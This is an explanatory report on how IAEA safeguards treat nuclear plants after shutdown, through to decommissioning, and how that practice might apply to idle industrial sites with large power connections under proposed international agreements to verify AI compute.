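# Safeguards on closed nuclear facilities as a model for dormant sites with large power connections

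## Why closed nuclear plants and idle power connections raise the same question

Nuclear safeguards are the measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not use nuclear material or facilities to make weapons. They continue after a plant closes. A closed reactor may still have its vessel, pumps and control room, so its owner can often restart it sooner than a newcomer could build one. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a shut-down facility as one that is not in operation but contains nuclear material and "could be restarted in a ...". Inspectors keep their rights there until the IAEA determines that the material has been removed and that the equipment needed to run the facility is gone or unusable. By March 2023, more than 200 nuclear facilities had permanently stopped operating, according to Wagman, in *Applying Nuclear Safeguards During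 Decommissioning*.

Some ordinary industrial sites pose a similar problem for limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train and run the largest AI models in data centers that hold thousands of specialized chips and draw as much electricity as a heavy factory. An idle cryptocurrency mine, a shuttered smelter or a retired power plant may have no AI chips but still have the power lines and substation that such a data center needs. If governments agreed to limit AI and declare the locations of their data centers to each other, the declarations would omit these sites, which might be among the quickest places to set up an undeclared data center.

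### What a state owes the nuclear inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The five have no such duty, although each has voluntarily accepted some safeguards. This complicates using the model for AI, because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have never been legally required to accept comprehensive safeguards.

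A comprehensive safeguards agreement aims at the "timely detection" of any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, meaning roughly enough that a bomb can no longer be ruled out. The IAEA glossary puts this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. How soon a diversion must be detected depends on the conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal weapon components. This is estimated at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These figures assume that the state already has working plants and has tested its processes. The IAEA therefore already estimates how long it would take to turn something harmless into something forbidden, and it uses these estimates to plan how often to check.

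In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors affirmed that the Agency must verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct, but the original agreements gave inspectors few tools for finding what a state had left out. In 1997 the Board approved the model for an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the Agency more information and wider access. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) explains that inspectors in a state with an Additional Protocol may ask for complementary access to places beyond their routine inspections, for purposes that include confirming that a facility is decommissioned. It also explains that the state must keep declaring the sites of facilities that have closed down.

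The legal definition of "facility" has two parts. The first lists types of installation: reactors, critical facilities (research assemblies that can sustain a chain reaction), separate stores, and plants that convert, enrich, reprocess or fabricate nuclear material. The second covers any other location that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material. For plutonium, an effective kilogram is one kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 25 kilograms at 20 percent (25 × 0.2² = 1) count the same as 400 kilograms at 5 percent. Hospitals and universities with smaller amounts fall into a category with lighter requirements. A steelworks with a large grid connection falls into neither category, since it has no nuclear purpose and no nuclear material.

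A state must describe a facility long before it holds nuclear material. The state sends preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build the plant or authorize its construction, whichever comes first. It sends a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, and another, based on the plant as built, at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The questionnaire covers the plant's purpose, capacity and location, the layout of the important equipment, the flow of material, and the operator's accounting procedures. Inspectors then check the building against the description in visits called design information verification. They have the right to do this from before construction until final decommissioning.

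This is probably the best nuclear precedent for declaring a site that is not yet in use. But the duty begins only when a state decides to build a nuclear plant, so no state has to declare a stretch of riverbank just because it would suit a reactor.

Inspectors track both material and equipment throughout. Operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, and the Agency checks these against its own measurements. While examining each facility's design, the Agency also draws up an essential equipment list, which names the equipment, systems and structures the plant cannot operate without. According to Wagman, at the end of a plant's life the Agency must verify that all nuclear material has left for a known location and that the essential equipment has been removed or made inoperable. For a reactor, the last and most important item is the core. A plant can therefore remain subject to inspection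 after all its fuel has gone, because a state could bring fuel back to a working reactor.

### What proposed AI agreements would have states declare

No international agreement of this kind on AI is in force. In September 2026, the two leading powers, the United States and China, set up a dialogue that was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and for a channel through which each side can reach the other about AI incidents. They contain nothing about declaring chips or data centers.

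Proposals go much further. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Much of the technical literature starts from a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an agreement must therefore verify all computing above the threshold, so it must specify which types of chip to track. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the IAEA a "frequently cited reference point" and rates physical inspections of data centers as feasible now, but says they take a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously.

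One of the fullest draft agreements comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress toward such systems. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would immediately affect AI developers, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

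Nobody can see a training run from outside, so the draft also controls the chips. It measures them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Any connected or co-located set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be kept in a facility that the state has declared and inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all private individuals fall below the threshold.

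The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. An H100 works about twice as fast at the lower 8-bit precision, and Scher and colleagues assume that a training run uses half of the chips' theoretical speed. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, which reaches the monitoring threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations in 7.3 days and the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the chip limit could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but would need great patience to break the ban. Scher and colleagues treat all these figures as guesses that negotiators would revise, and they concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

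Each state would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to gather its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state must then update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken or surplus chips count as working ones until the coalition's technical body certifies their destruction. The draft also requires the technical body to oversee the process when a chip factory shuts down or changes its purpose, and monitoring ends only if that process goes satisfactorily.

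Both of those last provisions resemble the nuclear practice of checking an owner's claim that something is finished, but neither extends to an empty building. The draft's definition of AI hardware includes power supplies and cooling equipment, and the draft lists monitoring power consumption among the ways to find hidden chips. But the register covers only chips, so a hall with a 100-megawatt substation and no chips would not appear in it.

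### Hidden uses and hidden data centers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines what a verifier would have to establish under any set of rules, and does not propose a treaty itself. It covers large-scale computing, defined as thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months, which is far above a threshold of 16 chips. Organizations that own or use computing on this scale would declare which large clusters they own and what they do with them. Declarations about use are more sensitive because they include the models themselves, and the framework relies on technology that would let an inspector test a declaration without taking away its contents.

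Verification then consists of four tasks. Inspectors check whether the owner's declarations are accurate and whether the declared activity complies with the rules. They also look for undeclared activity at known data centers, such as a company's secret training job, and for hidden data centers, such as one run by a state. Baker and colleagues separate the last two tasks because they call for different methods. Inspectors can catch hidden use of a known data center by accounting for everything its chips do, but they must find a hidden data center before they can inspect it.

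The framework began as one that the IAEA uses. IAEA guidance sets three objectives for every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. The second objective corresponds closely to detecting hidden uses, and the third to detecting hidden data centers. The Additional Protocol exists largely to meet the third.

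An evader will choose whichever of the four tasks the verifier does worst, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. Finding hidden data centers could well be that part, depending on their size. According to the notes to a companion version of the institute's draft, on the website If Anyone Builds It, data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably locate those with about 10,000. The notes say it is unclear whether they could locate those with 1,000, and that the search would probably become quite difficult below 100.

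Idle industrial sites are relevant to this last task, though they fit it imperfectly. An empty smelter is at most a place where a hidden data center might one day appear, not a violation in itself. Inspectors could use a list of such places to decide where to look. Baker and colleagues considered whether a verifier could account for electricity instead of chips, but preferred chips because electricity has so many other uses that tracking it would intrude on a great deal of unrelated activity. Listing large idle connections is a much smaller undertaking than accounting for how people use power, but the objection still applies in part, since most owners of idle connections have no interest in AI.

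### Sites with power and no chips

A dormant powered site is an idle or underused industrial site that keeps a large grid connection or the equipment for one. Three kinds come up most readily:

- A cryptocurrency mine is a building full of specialized computers that earn digital currency by performing calculations, and when the currency's price falls or power becomes dear, its owner may switch them off and keep the connection.
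- A smelter extracts metal from ore, and an aluminum smelter does so with a very large and steady electric current, so its substation can outlast the business it served.
- A retired power plant once sent electricity out to the grid, and the lines and switchgear that carried it away may, with some changes, bring electricity in.

These sites all have latent compute capacity, which is the AI computing a site could host if someone installed the chips. Dividing the available power by the power each chip needs gives a rough estimate. If an H100 takes 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling, a 100-megawatt connection could support about 70,000 of them. On the assumptions behind the 16-chip limit, a cluster of that size would pass the draft's ban threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about four hours. Real clusters lose efficiency as they grow, so the actual time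 would be longer, but still only hours or days.

Once the chips are running, an inspector has almost no time left, so most of the warning has to come earlier, while someone is buying chips, moving them and fitting out a building. Owners have already turned some mines and other industrial sites into AI data centers. For a dormant site, the conversion time runs from the decision to convert it until AI chips are running there. The shorter that time is, the more an outsider might want to know about the site beforehand.

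A list of sites with large power connections could not be used to enforce the draft's threshold, because sixteen H100s need little more than 20 kilowatts, which a modest commercial building can supply. It could help only with clusters of thousands of chips or more, the scale that Baker and colleagues have in mind. Dormant sites are also useless for computing without chips, which the draft would already have states register and track. A list of these sites would therefore be useful mainly where that tracking had failed, or where a state was preparing to leave the agreement and wanted to move fast.

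Nuclear safeguards apply to facilities even before nuclear material first arrives and after the last of it is removed. But those facilities were all designed for nuclear work. A substation outside a closed smelter can supply a data center, a battery factory or another smelter equally well. Should a state have to declare it because of what it could power?

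## How a nuclear facility passes from shutdown to decommissioned status

A state's obligations to inspectors after a plant stops running depend on the plant's status. The IAEA glossary divides a facility's life into six phases: planned, under construction, in operation, shut-down, closed-down, and decommissioned for safeguards purposes. The last three differ mainly in whether nuclear material is still there and whether the plant could run if someone brought material back. A shut-down facility still has material. A closed-down facility has none but may still have all its machinery. A decommissioned facility has no material, and its essential machinery has been removed or is unusable.

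The glossary has no legal status, and the IAEA warns in the foreword against using it to settle disputes over definitions. The binding text is Article 18 of the Additional Protocol, which defines closed-down and decommissioned facilities in words similar to the glossary's but does not define shut-down ones. The comprehensive safeguards agreements, whose model dates from 1972, define none of the three terms.

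### While nuclear material remains

The glossary lists three kinds of shutdown: shutdown for maintenance or modification, extended shutdown, and permanent shutdown. Accounting for nuclear material continues much as before in all three. In Britain, for example, operators must report each month's changes in their nuclear material within 15 days of the end of the month and send the regulator a program of activities every year. These duties continue to apply after a plant stops because *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) define "operator" to include anyone closing down or decommissioning a plant.

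Permanent shutdown begins when the operations that the state declared as the facility's purpose have stopped for good, but some material remains. *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026), the UK government's response to a consultation on British safeguards law, describes stopping for good as "a deliberate decision". Inspectors cannot measure intention, but permanent shutdown removes few of the state's obligations. The state updates the plant's design information to record the new status, and inspectors continue to check the material.

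To move the facility beyond shutdown, the operator has to remove the nuclear material. At a reactor, this means shipping the spent fuel to another facility in a series of transfers. According to Wagman, inspectors typically install extra surveillance or monitoring equipment for these transfers and regularly review the recordings so that they can follow the fuel to its new store. The IAEA also encourages the state to submit its dismantling plans from time to time.

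Plants that handle material as powder, liquid or gas are harder to empty. Some uranium or plutonium stays behind in pipes and filters, and if it has plated onto the walls of fixed piping, workers may have to take the piping apart to recover it. They may therefore dismantle much of an old enrichment or reprocessing plant while it is still officially shut down. The glossary lists dismantling among the activities that can take place during permanent shutdown.

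### Closed-down plants, preserved or half dismantled

A facility becomes closed-down when the last nuclear material has left, including any stored waste that contains nuclear material. It stays closed-down until the IAEA determines that it is decommissioned. During this time the state has little or nothing to report about material, but it must keep the design information up to date as workers remove equipment.

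Faucett and Finch (2022), in *Knowledge Transfer and Training in Safeguards for Decommissioned Nuclear Facilities*, report that as a facility moves towards decommissioned status, inspectors shift their attention from its shrinking stock of material to changes in its design and whether its equipment still works. This is a considerable part of the IAEA's work. They estimated that nearly a quarter of the facilities under IAEA safeguards were not operating.

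Stern and Moran (2018), in *Safeguards for the Decommissioning of Nuclear Facilities*, divide closed-down facilities into two kinds. A facility "closed down in a state of preservation" has no nuclear material, but its owner could bring it back into operation. At a facility "closed down in a state of decommissioning", workers are already removing the equipment. Stern and Moran add that some facilities will not follow this sequence, because operators start dismantling one area before they have emptied another. The IAEA did not adopt this distinction in its glossary four years later, so a state cannot declare a plant "preserved". The distinction is still useful because it separates plants that a state might restart fairly soon from plants that it would have to rebuild.

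Of all the nuclear cases, the preserved plant is most like a dormant powered site. The owner has announced that operations are over and there is nothing sensitive on the premises, but the machinery is ready to use, and owners of closed reactors have occasionally changed their minds. The IAEA keeps inspecting such a plant whatever the owner says it intends.

The two definitions of "closed-down" differ by one word. Article 18 requires that operations have stopped, while the glossary requires that they have stopped "permanently". A plant emptied of nuclear material for a long refit would be closed-down under Article 18 but would not fit any glossary status well, since a shut-down facility still contains material and a closed-down one has stopped for good. This probably matters little in practice, because the plant remains under safeguards with either definition.

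### Why a closed-down plant still counts as part of a site

The Additional Protocol also requires a state to declare each of its nuclear sites, describe every building there and its use, supply a map, and update all this every year. Article 18 defines a site as the area that the state has marked out in a facility's design information, and the definition expressly includes closed-down facilities. The state must therefore keep describing the offices, workshops and sheds around a closed-down reactor, even if its fuel was removed ten years ago.

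A site also includes installations next to the facility that provide or use essential services, such as waste stores and certain hot cells, which are heavily shielded rooms where operators handle radioactive material by remote control. A closed place that only ever used small quantities of nuclear material counts as a site only if it had hot cells or was used to convert, enrich or reprocess nuclear material or make it into fuel. A closed university laboratory would usually not count, but a small pilot plant for reprocessing would.

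When the last facility in the area is decommissioned, the area stops being a site and the state no longer has to describe it each year. Inspectors can still ask for complementary access to the decommissioned facility.

### Who declares and who determines

Wagman sets out the final steps for a reactor, which run in a fixed order. Once the operator has removed the fuel and dealt with the essential equipment, the state sends the IAEA a final version of the design information, which serves as its formal notice that the facility is decommissioned. Inspectors verify this at the plant. The IAEA then determines whether the facility is decommissioned, and it ends routine inspections and design visits only after that determination.

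The state chooses when to ask for a facility to be treated as decommissioned, and the IAEA decides whether it qualifies. A state that wants to keep a plant in reserve therefore cannot end inspections just by declaring it decommissioned. Neither Article 18 nor the glossary sets a deadline, and a plant can remain closed-down for decades. To qualify, the facility's condition must be such that it "can no longer be used to handle, process or utilize nuclear material", but the owner does not have to demolish the building.

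Article 18 describes this condition but does not name anyone to judge whether it has been met. The IAEA's claim to that role makes most sense in light of the older agreements, which apply to reactors, enrichment plants and other listed types of installation. A reactor without fuel is still a reactor, so someone has to decide when it stops being one. *Considerations for Safeguards Implementation in the Post-Operational Facility Life Cycle*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, gives the working interpretation that obligations under a comprehensive safeguards agreement last until the IAEA has made its determination.

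The same paper raises the question of whether a facility's status should depend on facts about the state as well as the plant. There is a reasonable case for this, since a preserved reprocessing plant is more worrying in a country with a large stock of spent fuel than in one with none. But a status that varied by country would invite accusations of favoritism, which the present definitions avoid because they depend only on the facility.

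### The safety regulator's different question

Safety regulators use the word "decommissioning" in a different sense. In the safety standards quoted in the IAEA's *Decommissioning of Medical Industrial and Research Facilities*, it means the administrative and technical steps that allow a regulator to lift some or all of its controls on a facility. Those controls exist to protect people from radiation. In the United States, the process ends with a radiation survey, after which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) terminates the license and releases the site for public or other use, as the NRC's *Decommissioning Nuclear Power Plants* explains.

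Delay can be useful for safety, but it does not by itself change a plant's safeguards status. An American operator may decontaminate and dismantle a plant promptly, or may first leave it in safe storage while the radioactivity decays, which makes the later work easier. Storage can generally last up to 50 years, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Decommissioning Nuclear Power Plants*. For safeguards purposes, the plant remains a closed-down facility throughout that time if its pumps, control room and reactor vessel are intact and usable. An operator might also satisfy the IAEA before the safety regulator, by cutting up the essential equipment while the building is still far too radioactive for the regulator to release.

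### How the statuses enter European and British law

The IAEA deals with states, but operators know what is in the building, so domestic or regional law has to require them to report it.

In the European Union, this is the task of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, under which the European Commission has its own safeguards inspectors. *Council Decision (Euratom) 2025/492* (2025) approved the text of a new safeguards regulation in February 2025, and on 26 May the text became *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (2025). In the approved text, a facility counts as an installation from the planning stage until its decommissioning is confirmed. The definition of a site includes closed-down installations, as in the Additional Protocol.

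The regulation also has a category that the IAEA glossary lacks, "under decommissioning", which applies while work is going on to dismantle an installation, recover its nuclear material or disable its essential equipment. Because the category describes an activity, it can apply to a plant with or without nuclear material, and so covers facilities that depart from the usual sequence. It also nearly puts Stern and Moran's distinction into law, because a closed-down installation that is not under decommissioning is more or less a preserved one.

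The European definitions require verification before an installation is considered closed-down or decommissioned, but they do not specify who must do it. According to the preamble, the Commission should give operators timely feedback on matters such as the list of essential equipment for their installation, but in many cases this does not depend on the Commission alone. The other party is presumably the IAEA in most cases, so an operator may have to wait for two inspectorates to agree on what equipment must be removed. The questionnaires for reactors and most other plants have a section for post-operation information, but those for geological repositories and for places with small amounts of material do not.

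Britain has run its own safeguards system since leaving Euratom, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is the regulator. Under the 2019 regulations, a facility is closed down once the ONR has confirmed that operations have stopped and the nuclear material has been removed. The operator must keep reporting design changes until the ONR confirms in writing that the facility is fully decommissioned. The original definition of "decommissioned" covered only structures and equipment. The UK government's draft of *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) added that operations must have stopped permanently and the nuclear material must have been removed. It also changed the term to "decommissioned for safeguards purposes", which should reduce confusion with the safety regulator's meaning. Operators give the facility's status in a new questionnaire, which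 is based on the IAEA's and lists the glossary's phases as examples.

These amendments came into force on 10 July 2026, according to NetRegs' *What's new in legislation, policy and strategy* (2026), and the ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026) confirms the month. Operators have three years to move to the new questionnaires.

Britain must report changes in a facility's design information to the IAEA within 30 days. Before the amendments, operators could take all 30 days to report a change, which left the regulator no time to check it, as a minister explained to the House of Lords in the debate recorded in Hansard's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). The draft gave operators 15 days, but the government extended this to 23 after they objected. The amendments also increase the time operators must keep their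 accounting records from five years to 30, which is more sensible for plants that may stand closed for a generation.

Under another change, an operator that converts one type of nuclear facility into another, such as a fuel fabrication plant into a store, must now tell the ONR as soon as it decides to do so. The draft then requires it to submit the final design at least 200 days before work begins, and a description of the facility as built at least 200 days before nuclear material arrives. Failing to declare such a change is an offence. A verifier would want similar notice before an idle smelter became a data center, but the British rule covers only changes from one nuclear use to another. An owner who wanted to put a data center in an old reactor hall would have to get the reactor decommissioned, which would end the duty to report.

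Under British law, the ONR, a national regulator, makes the final decision. The IAEA makes its own determinations under a voluntary agreement with the United Kingdom, but Britain has put the IAEA's statuses into its own law and attached criminal penalties to some of the reporting duties. This is a modest precedent for the United States and China, which might more readily impose such duties on their own companies than accept an international inspector's determination.

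### One reactor from start to finish

Vandellós 1, on Spain's Catalan coast, was a 480-megawatt gas-cooled power reactor with a graphite core. It ran for about 18 years, until a turbine fire in October 1989 left it too expensive to repair. The World Nuclear Association's *Decommissioning Nuclear Facilities* gives the main dates of its closure. The statuses in the table are inferred from the definitions, and the dates when the fuel left are approximate.

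| Period | Condition of the plant | Safeguards status |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 to 1989 | Running | In operation |
| 1989 to 1990 | Idle after the fire, future undecided | Shut-down |
| 1990 to the mid-1990s | Closed for good, fuel leaving for France | Permanently shut-down |
| Mid-1990s to about 1998 | Fuel gone, main dismantling not yet begun | Closed-down, not yet in dismantling |
| About 1998 to 2003 | Dismantling of most of the plant | Closed-down, in dismantling |
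| 2003 to about 2033 | Reactor sealed while radioactivity decays | Closed-down, or decommissioned if the IAEA is satisfied |
| After about 2033 | Removal of what is left | Decommissioned once the IAEA is satisfied |

The early stages went fairly quickly. The owner needed less than a year to decide that the shutdown was permanent, and several more years to remove the fuel. A water-cooled reactor would probably take about as long, since its spent fuel normally has to cool in a pool for a few years before it can go into dry casks. If the casks stay on the same site, the reactor can still become closed-down, but the cask store may count as a separate facility, and safeguards continue there.

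Dismantling took 63 months and cost €93 million, and it allowed the Spanish waste agency, ENRESA, to release much of the site in 2003. ENRESA left the reactor itself in place to wait about 30 years, by which time its radioactivity will have fallen by 95 percent and dismantling it will be safer for workers.

Safeguards during the wait depend on whether the sealed remains could work as a reactor again. If removing the surrounding equipment has made the core inoperable, the IAEA can determine that the plant is decommissioned long before anyone opens the vessel. If the core must be removed first, Vandellós 1 will have been closed-down for nearly four decades by then, about twice as long as it ran.

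## What inspectors check once the nuclear material is gone

At a closed-down plant such as Vandellós 1, inspectors have no nuclear material to count, so they examine the building and its machinery instead.

### The right to visit an empty plant

Under paragraph 48 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, the agency may send inspectors to facilities, in cooperation with the state, to verify the design information the state has provided. The paragraph does not require nuclear material to be present and sets no end date. In its glossary, the IAEA calls this "a continuing right".

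Routine inspections depend much more on how much material a plant has, because the agreements limit the IAEA's inspection effort. For a reactor, the limit is 50 person-days a year. For most other plants that handle plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 percent, it is 30 × √L person-days or 450, whichever is larger. L is the plant's inventory, annual throughput or potential annual production, whichever is largest, in effective kilograms. A reprocessing plant with an L of 2,500 could receive up to 1,500 person-days of inspection a year. But if a plant's inventory and annual throughput are both 5 effective kilograms or less, as they are at an empty plant, the IAEA may make only one routine inspection a year.

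These limits do not apply to design information verification, which also gives inspectors access to more of the plant. During routine inspections they may go only to agreed "strategic points" and see the accounting records, but to verify the design they may also need to see store rooms, control rooms and other places that have never held nuclear material.

Visits to verify design information are partly meant to detect misuse, and a state could misuse an empty plant by bringing in undeclared nuclear material. A state could object that verification mainly prepares inspectors to account for nuclear material, and that an empty plant has none, but this objection is weak because it ignores the risk of misuse.

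While the area remains under safeguards, the state must also file a material balance report and an inventory listing for each physical inventory, even if both show no nuclear material. Inspectors can then check a formal declaration that the plant holds none, and any undeclared fuel they found would contradict it.

### Which equipment goes on the list

The IAEA usually draws up a facility's essential equipment list long before anyone considers closing the plant. According to the *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (IAEA, 2014), the list's main purpose is to help the Agency judge whether a facility is decommissioned. Before then, it also helps inspectors tell whether the plant is operating. The state must tell the IAEA before anyone changes equipment on the list.

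The guide gives six criteria for the list:

- whether the item is essential to the main process, which covers every step needed to make the plant's product
- whether buyers can easily obtain it on the open market
- whether it would be complex to modify, reinstall or repair
- whether inspectors could easily detect such work
- whether it is highly significant for safeguards
- whether its maker especially designed or prepared it for nuclear material.

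The guide does not explain how to weigh these criteria against each other, and the fourth could make a machine either more or less important to check. If inspectors could easily see someone reinstalling the machine, its absence is good evidence that the plant cannot run, but if they could not, it may need closer attention. The second criterion is easier to apply. An ordinary crane may be necessary for moving fuel, but removing it would delay a restart only by the time it takes to buy another.

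The list can also include equipment that only moves or stores material. The guide's examples are fuel-handling equipment, spent fuel ponds, transport containers and racks for fresh fuel. These contribute less directly to the plant's product, but the operator needs them to get material in and out.

For especially designed equipment, the guide refers to the export list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, and to Annex II of the Additional Protocol, which lists equipment whose export a state must report. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reproduces Annex II. Each facility has its own list, so the entries below are only likely ones, based on Annex II and the guide's examples.

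| Plant | Likely entry | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Pressure vessel | Contains the core |
| Reactor | Control rods | Regulate the chain reaction |
| Reactor | Primary coolant pumps | Move coolant through the core |
| Reactor | Fuel-loading machine | Puts fuel into the core and takes it out |
| Reactor | Spent fuel pond | Holds used fuel while it cools |
| Reprocessing plant | Chopping machine | Cuts up spent fuel so that acid can reach it |
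| Reprocessing plant | Dissolver | Dissolves the fuel in a tank shaped to prevent a chain reaction |
| Reprocessing plant | Solvent extractors | Separate uranium and plutonium from the waste |
| Reprocessing plant | Tanks for plutonium solution | Hold the product without risk of a chain reaction |

A power station's turbine is harder to classify. The station needs it to generate electricity, but a state that wanted plutonium could run the reactor without it, so the turbine would meet the first criterion but probably not the fifth. The substation is even less likely to be on the list. The IAEA could therefore find that a nuclear power plant was decommissioned while its grid connection, the part an AI developer would want, was still fully working.

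### What happens on a visit

Inspectors typically make design visits once a year. At an operating plant, they often combine these with the annual check of the nuclear material. At an empty plant, the design visit is the main inspection.

Whenever a state plans a change that matters for safeguards, such as removing a listed pump, it sends the IAEA an updated design information questionnaire. IAEA staff examine it and decide what needs checking. They then tell the national safeguards authority what the visit will cover, and the authority informs the operator. On the first day, everyone meets to go over the plan and arrange for the right engineers to be available. The IAEA can be more specific in advance if the questionnaire is detailed, but it cannot always name every room that inspectors will want to see.

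Next the inspectors walk through the plant and compare it with the drawings. They can measure rooms with a laser range finder and map complicated piping with a 3D laser scanner. They also look for ducts, hatches and other openings through which someone could move material. Photographs are useful because a visit a year later may involve different inspectors. Any photographs the operator considers sensitive can stay at the plant under an IAEA seal until the next visit.

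Inspectors can then record whether each item on the essential equipment list is still in place, whether it could work, and whether its condition matches the questionnaire. Many items will have changed since the last visit if the plant is being dismantled, but nothing should have changed in a preserved plant, so a newly repaired pump there would need explaining. Control room readings can also help show whether the plant is running.

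Seals and cameras cover some of the time between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a door, hatch or container, and does not need to be strong enough to stop them. Inspectors also seal rooms they expect to become too radioactive to enter, so they do not have to check the contents again. A camera can monitor a route that fuel would have to take. Dismantling complicates this because workers need to open doors and move large objects, which may block a camera's view. The IAEA may also want to check large shipping containers leaving the plant, to confirm that those declared empty are empty.

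Inspectors may also take environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A laboratory then looks for traces of uranium or plutonium, whose composition can show what kind of work took place. In the guide's example, inspectors sampled hot cells in an auxiliary building at a research reactor. Decades of declared work leave traces of nuclear material throughout an old plant, so finding them means little unless their composition conflicts with the plant's declared history.

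An inspector who notices something odd, such as a transport flask in an unexpected place, has to ask the operator or the national authority about it. Ideally they settle the matter during the visit, but the inspector can also report it and follow it up later.

The year between visits is longer than the one to three months a state might need to turn the plutonium in spent fuel into weapon components. But a closed-down plant cannot produce anything without material from elsewhere, and the IAEA tracks the state's declared material wherever it is. The visits are a second line of defense, and matter most if the state has undeclared material or has diverted declared material without the inspectors noticing. Visits to dormant powered sites would depend on tracking chips in much the same way.

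### When equipment counts as removed or inoperable

Removal is the simpler condition to check. When an operator has sent a reactor's core to a waste treatment facility, inspectors can see that the core is gone. But the definition of decommissioned status does not require anyone to destroy the equipment, so an operator could in principle move a set of solvent extractors to a warehouse in another town. The Additional Protocol's reporting rules for such equipment would not cover that move, because they apply only to exports and, if the IAEA asks, imports.

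The definition does not give an engineering standard for "inoperable", so the IAEA has to use judgment. The criteria for the equipment list suggest that repair should be complex, require parts that are hard to buy, and be noticeable to inspectors. Taking a fuse out of a control panel would meet none of these conditions. Cutting a dissolver into pieces would probably be enough, because the state would have to make or import a new one and install it in a heavily shielded room.

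All the essential equipment must be removed or disabled, even though losing one item may stop a plant from working, because a state can replace one part more easily than a dozen. With a complete list of disabled equipment, the IAEA also does not have to guess which repair the state would find hardest.

The glossary's definition of a decommissioned facility makes an exception for storage. The facility must be one that "can no longer be used" to handle, process or utilize nuclear material, but the storage test covers only current use, requiring that the facility "is not used to store" it. The exception is sensible because almost any dry room with a lock could store nuclear material, so an owner could pass a test of whether the building could store the material only by demolishing it. An empty industrial hall raises the same difficulty for AI, because it could always hold chips.

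As the operator removes equipment, the IAEA has less to check. Wagman writes that the Agency keeps reassessing its measures during decommissioning and revises them in consultation with the state. An operator who expects to close a plant can avoid problems by discussing these measures early, because inspectors may want to see an item before a crew cuts it up.

### Access after the final determination

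After the determination ends regular visits, inspectors can still return under the complementary access rules if the state has an Additional Protocol. Article 5.a.(iii) requires the state to give them access to any decommissioned facility, and Article 4.a.(iii) allows them to use that access as far as necessary to confirm the facility's declared status. According to the IAEA guide, this can include plants decommissioned before the state's comprehensive safeguards agreement came into force. The IAEA may never have inspected such a plant while it was running.

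The Protocol does not allow the IAEA to verify the state's information "mechanistically or systematically", so these visits cannot simply continue the annual ones. The IAEA must give written notice, normally at least 24 hours ahead, with its reasons and the activities it plans. Inspectors already on a site for a design visit or an inspection can ask to see any other place on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. They may therefore be able to visit a decommissioned reactor at two hours' notice if it shares a site with a working one, but they normally have to give a day's notice if it stands alone.

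A day's notice is probably enough to hide documents or a small container, but nobody could reassemble or dismantle a reactor in that time. Whether inspectors give two hours' notice or 24 should therefore seldom matter when they are checking whether a plant still lacks its heavy equipment.

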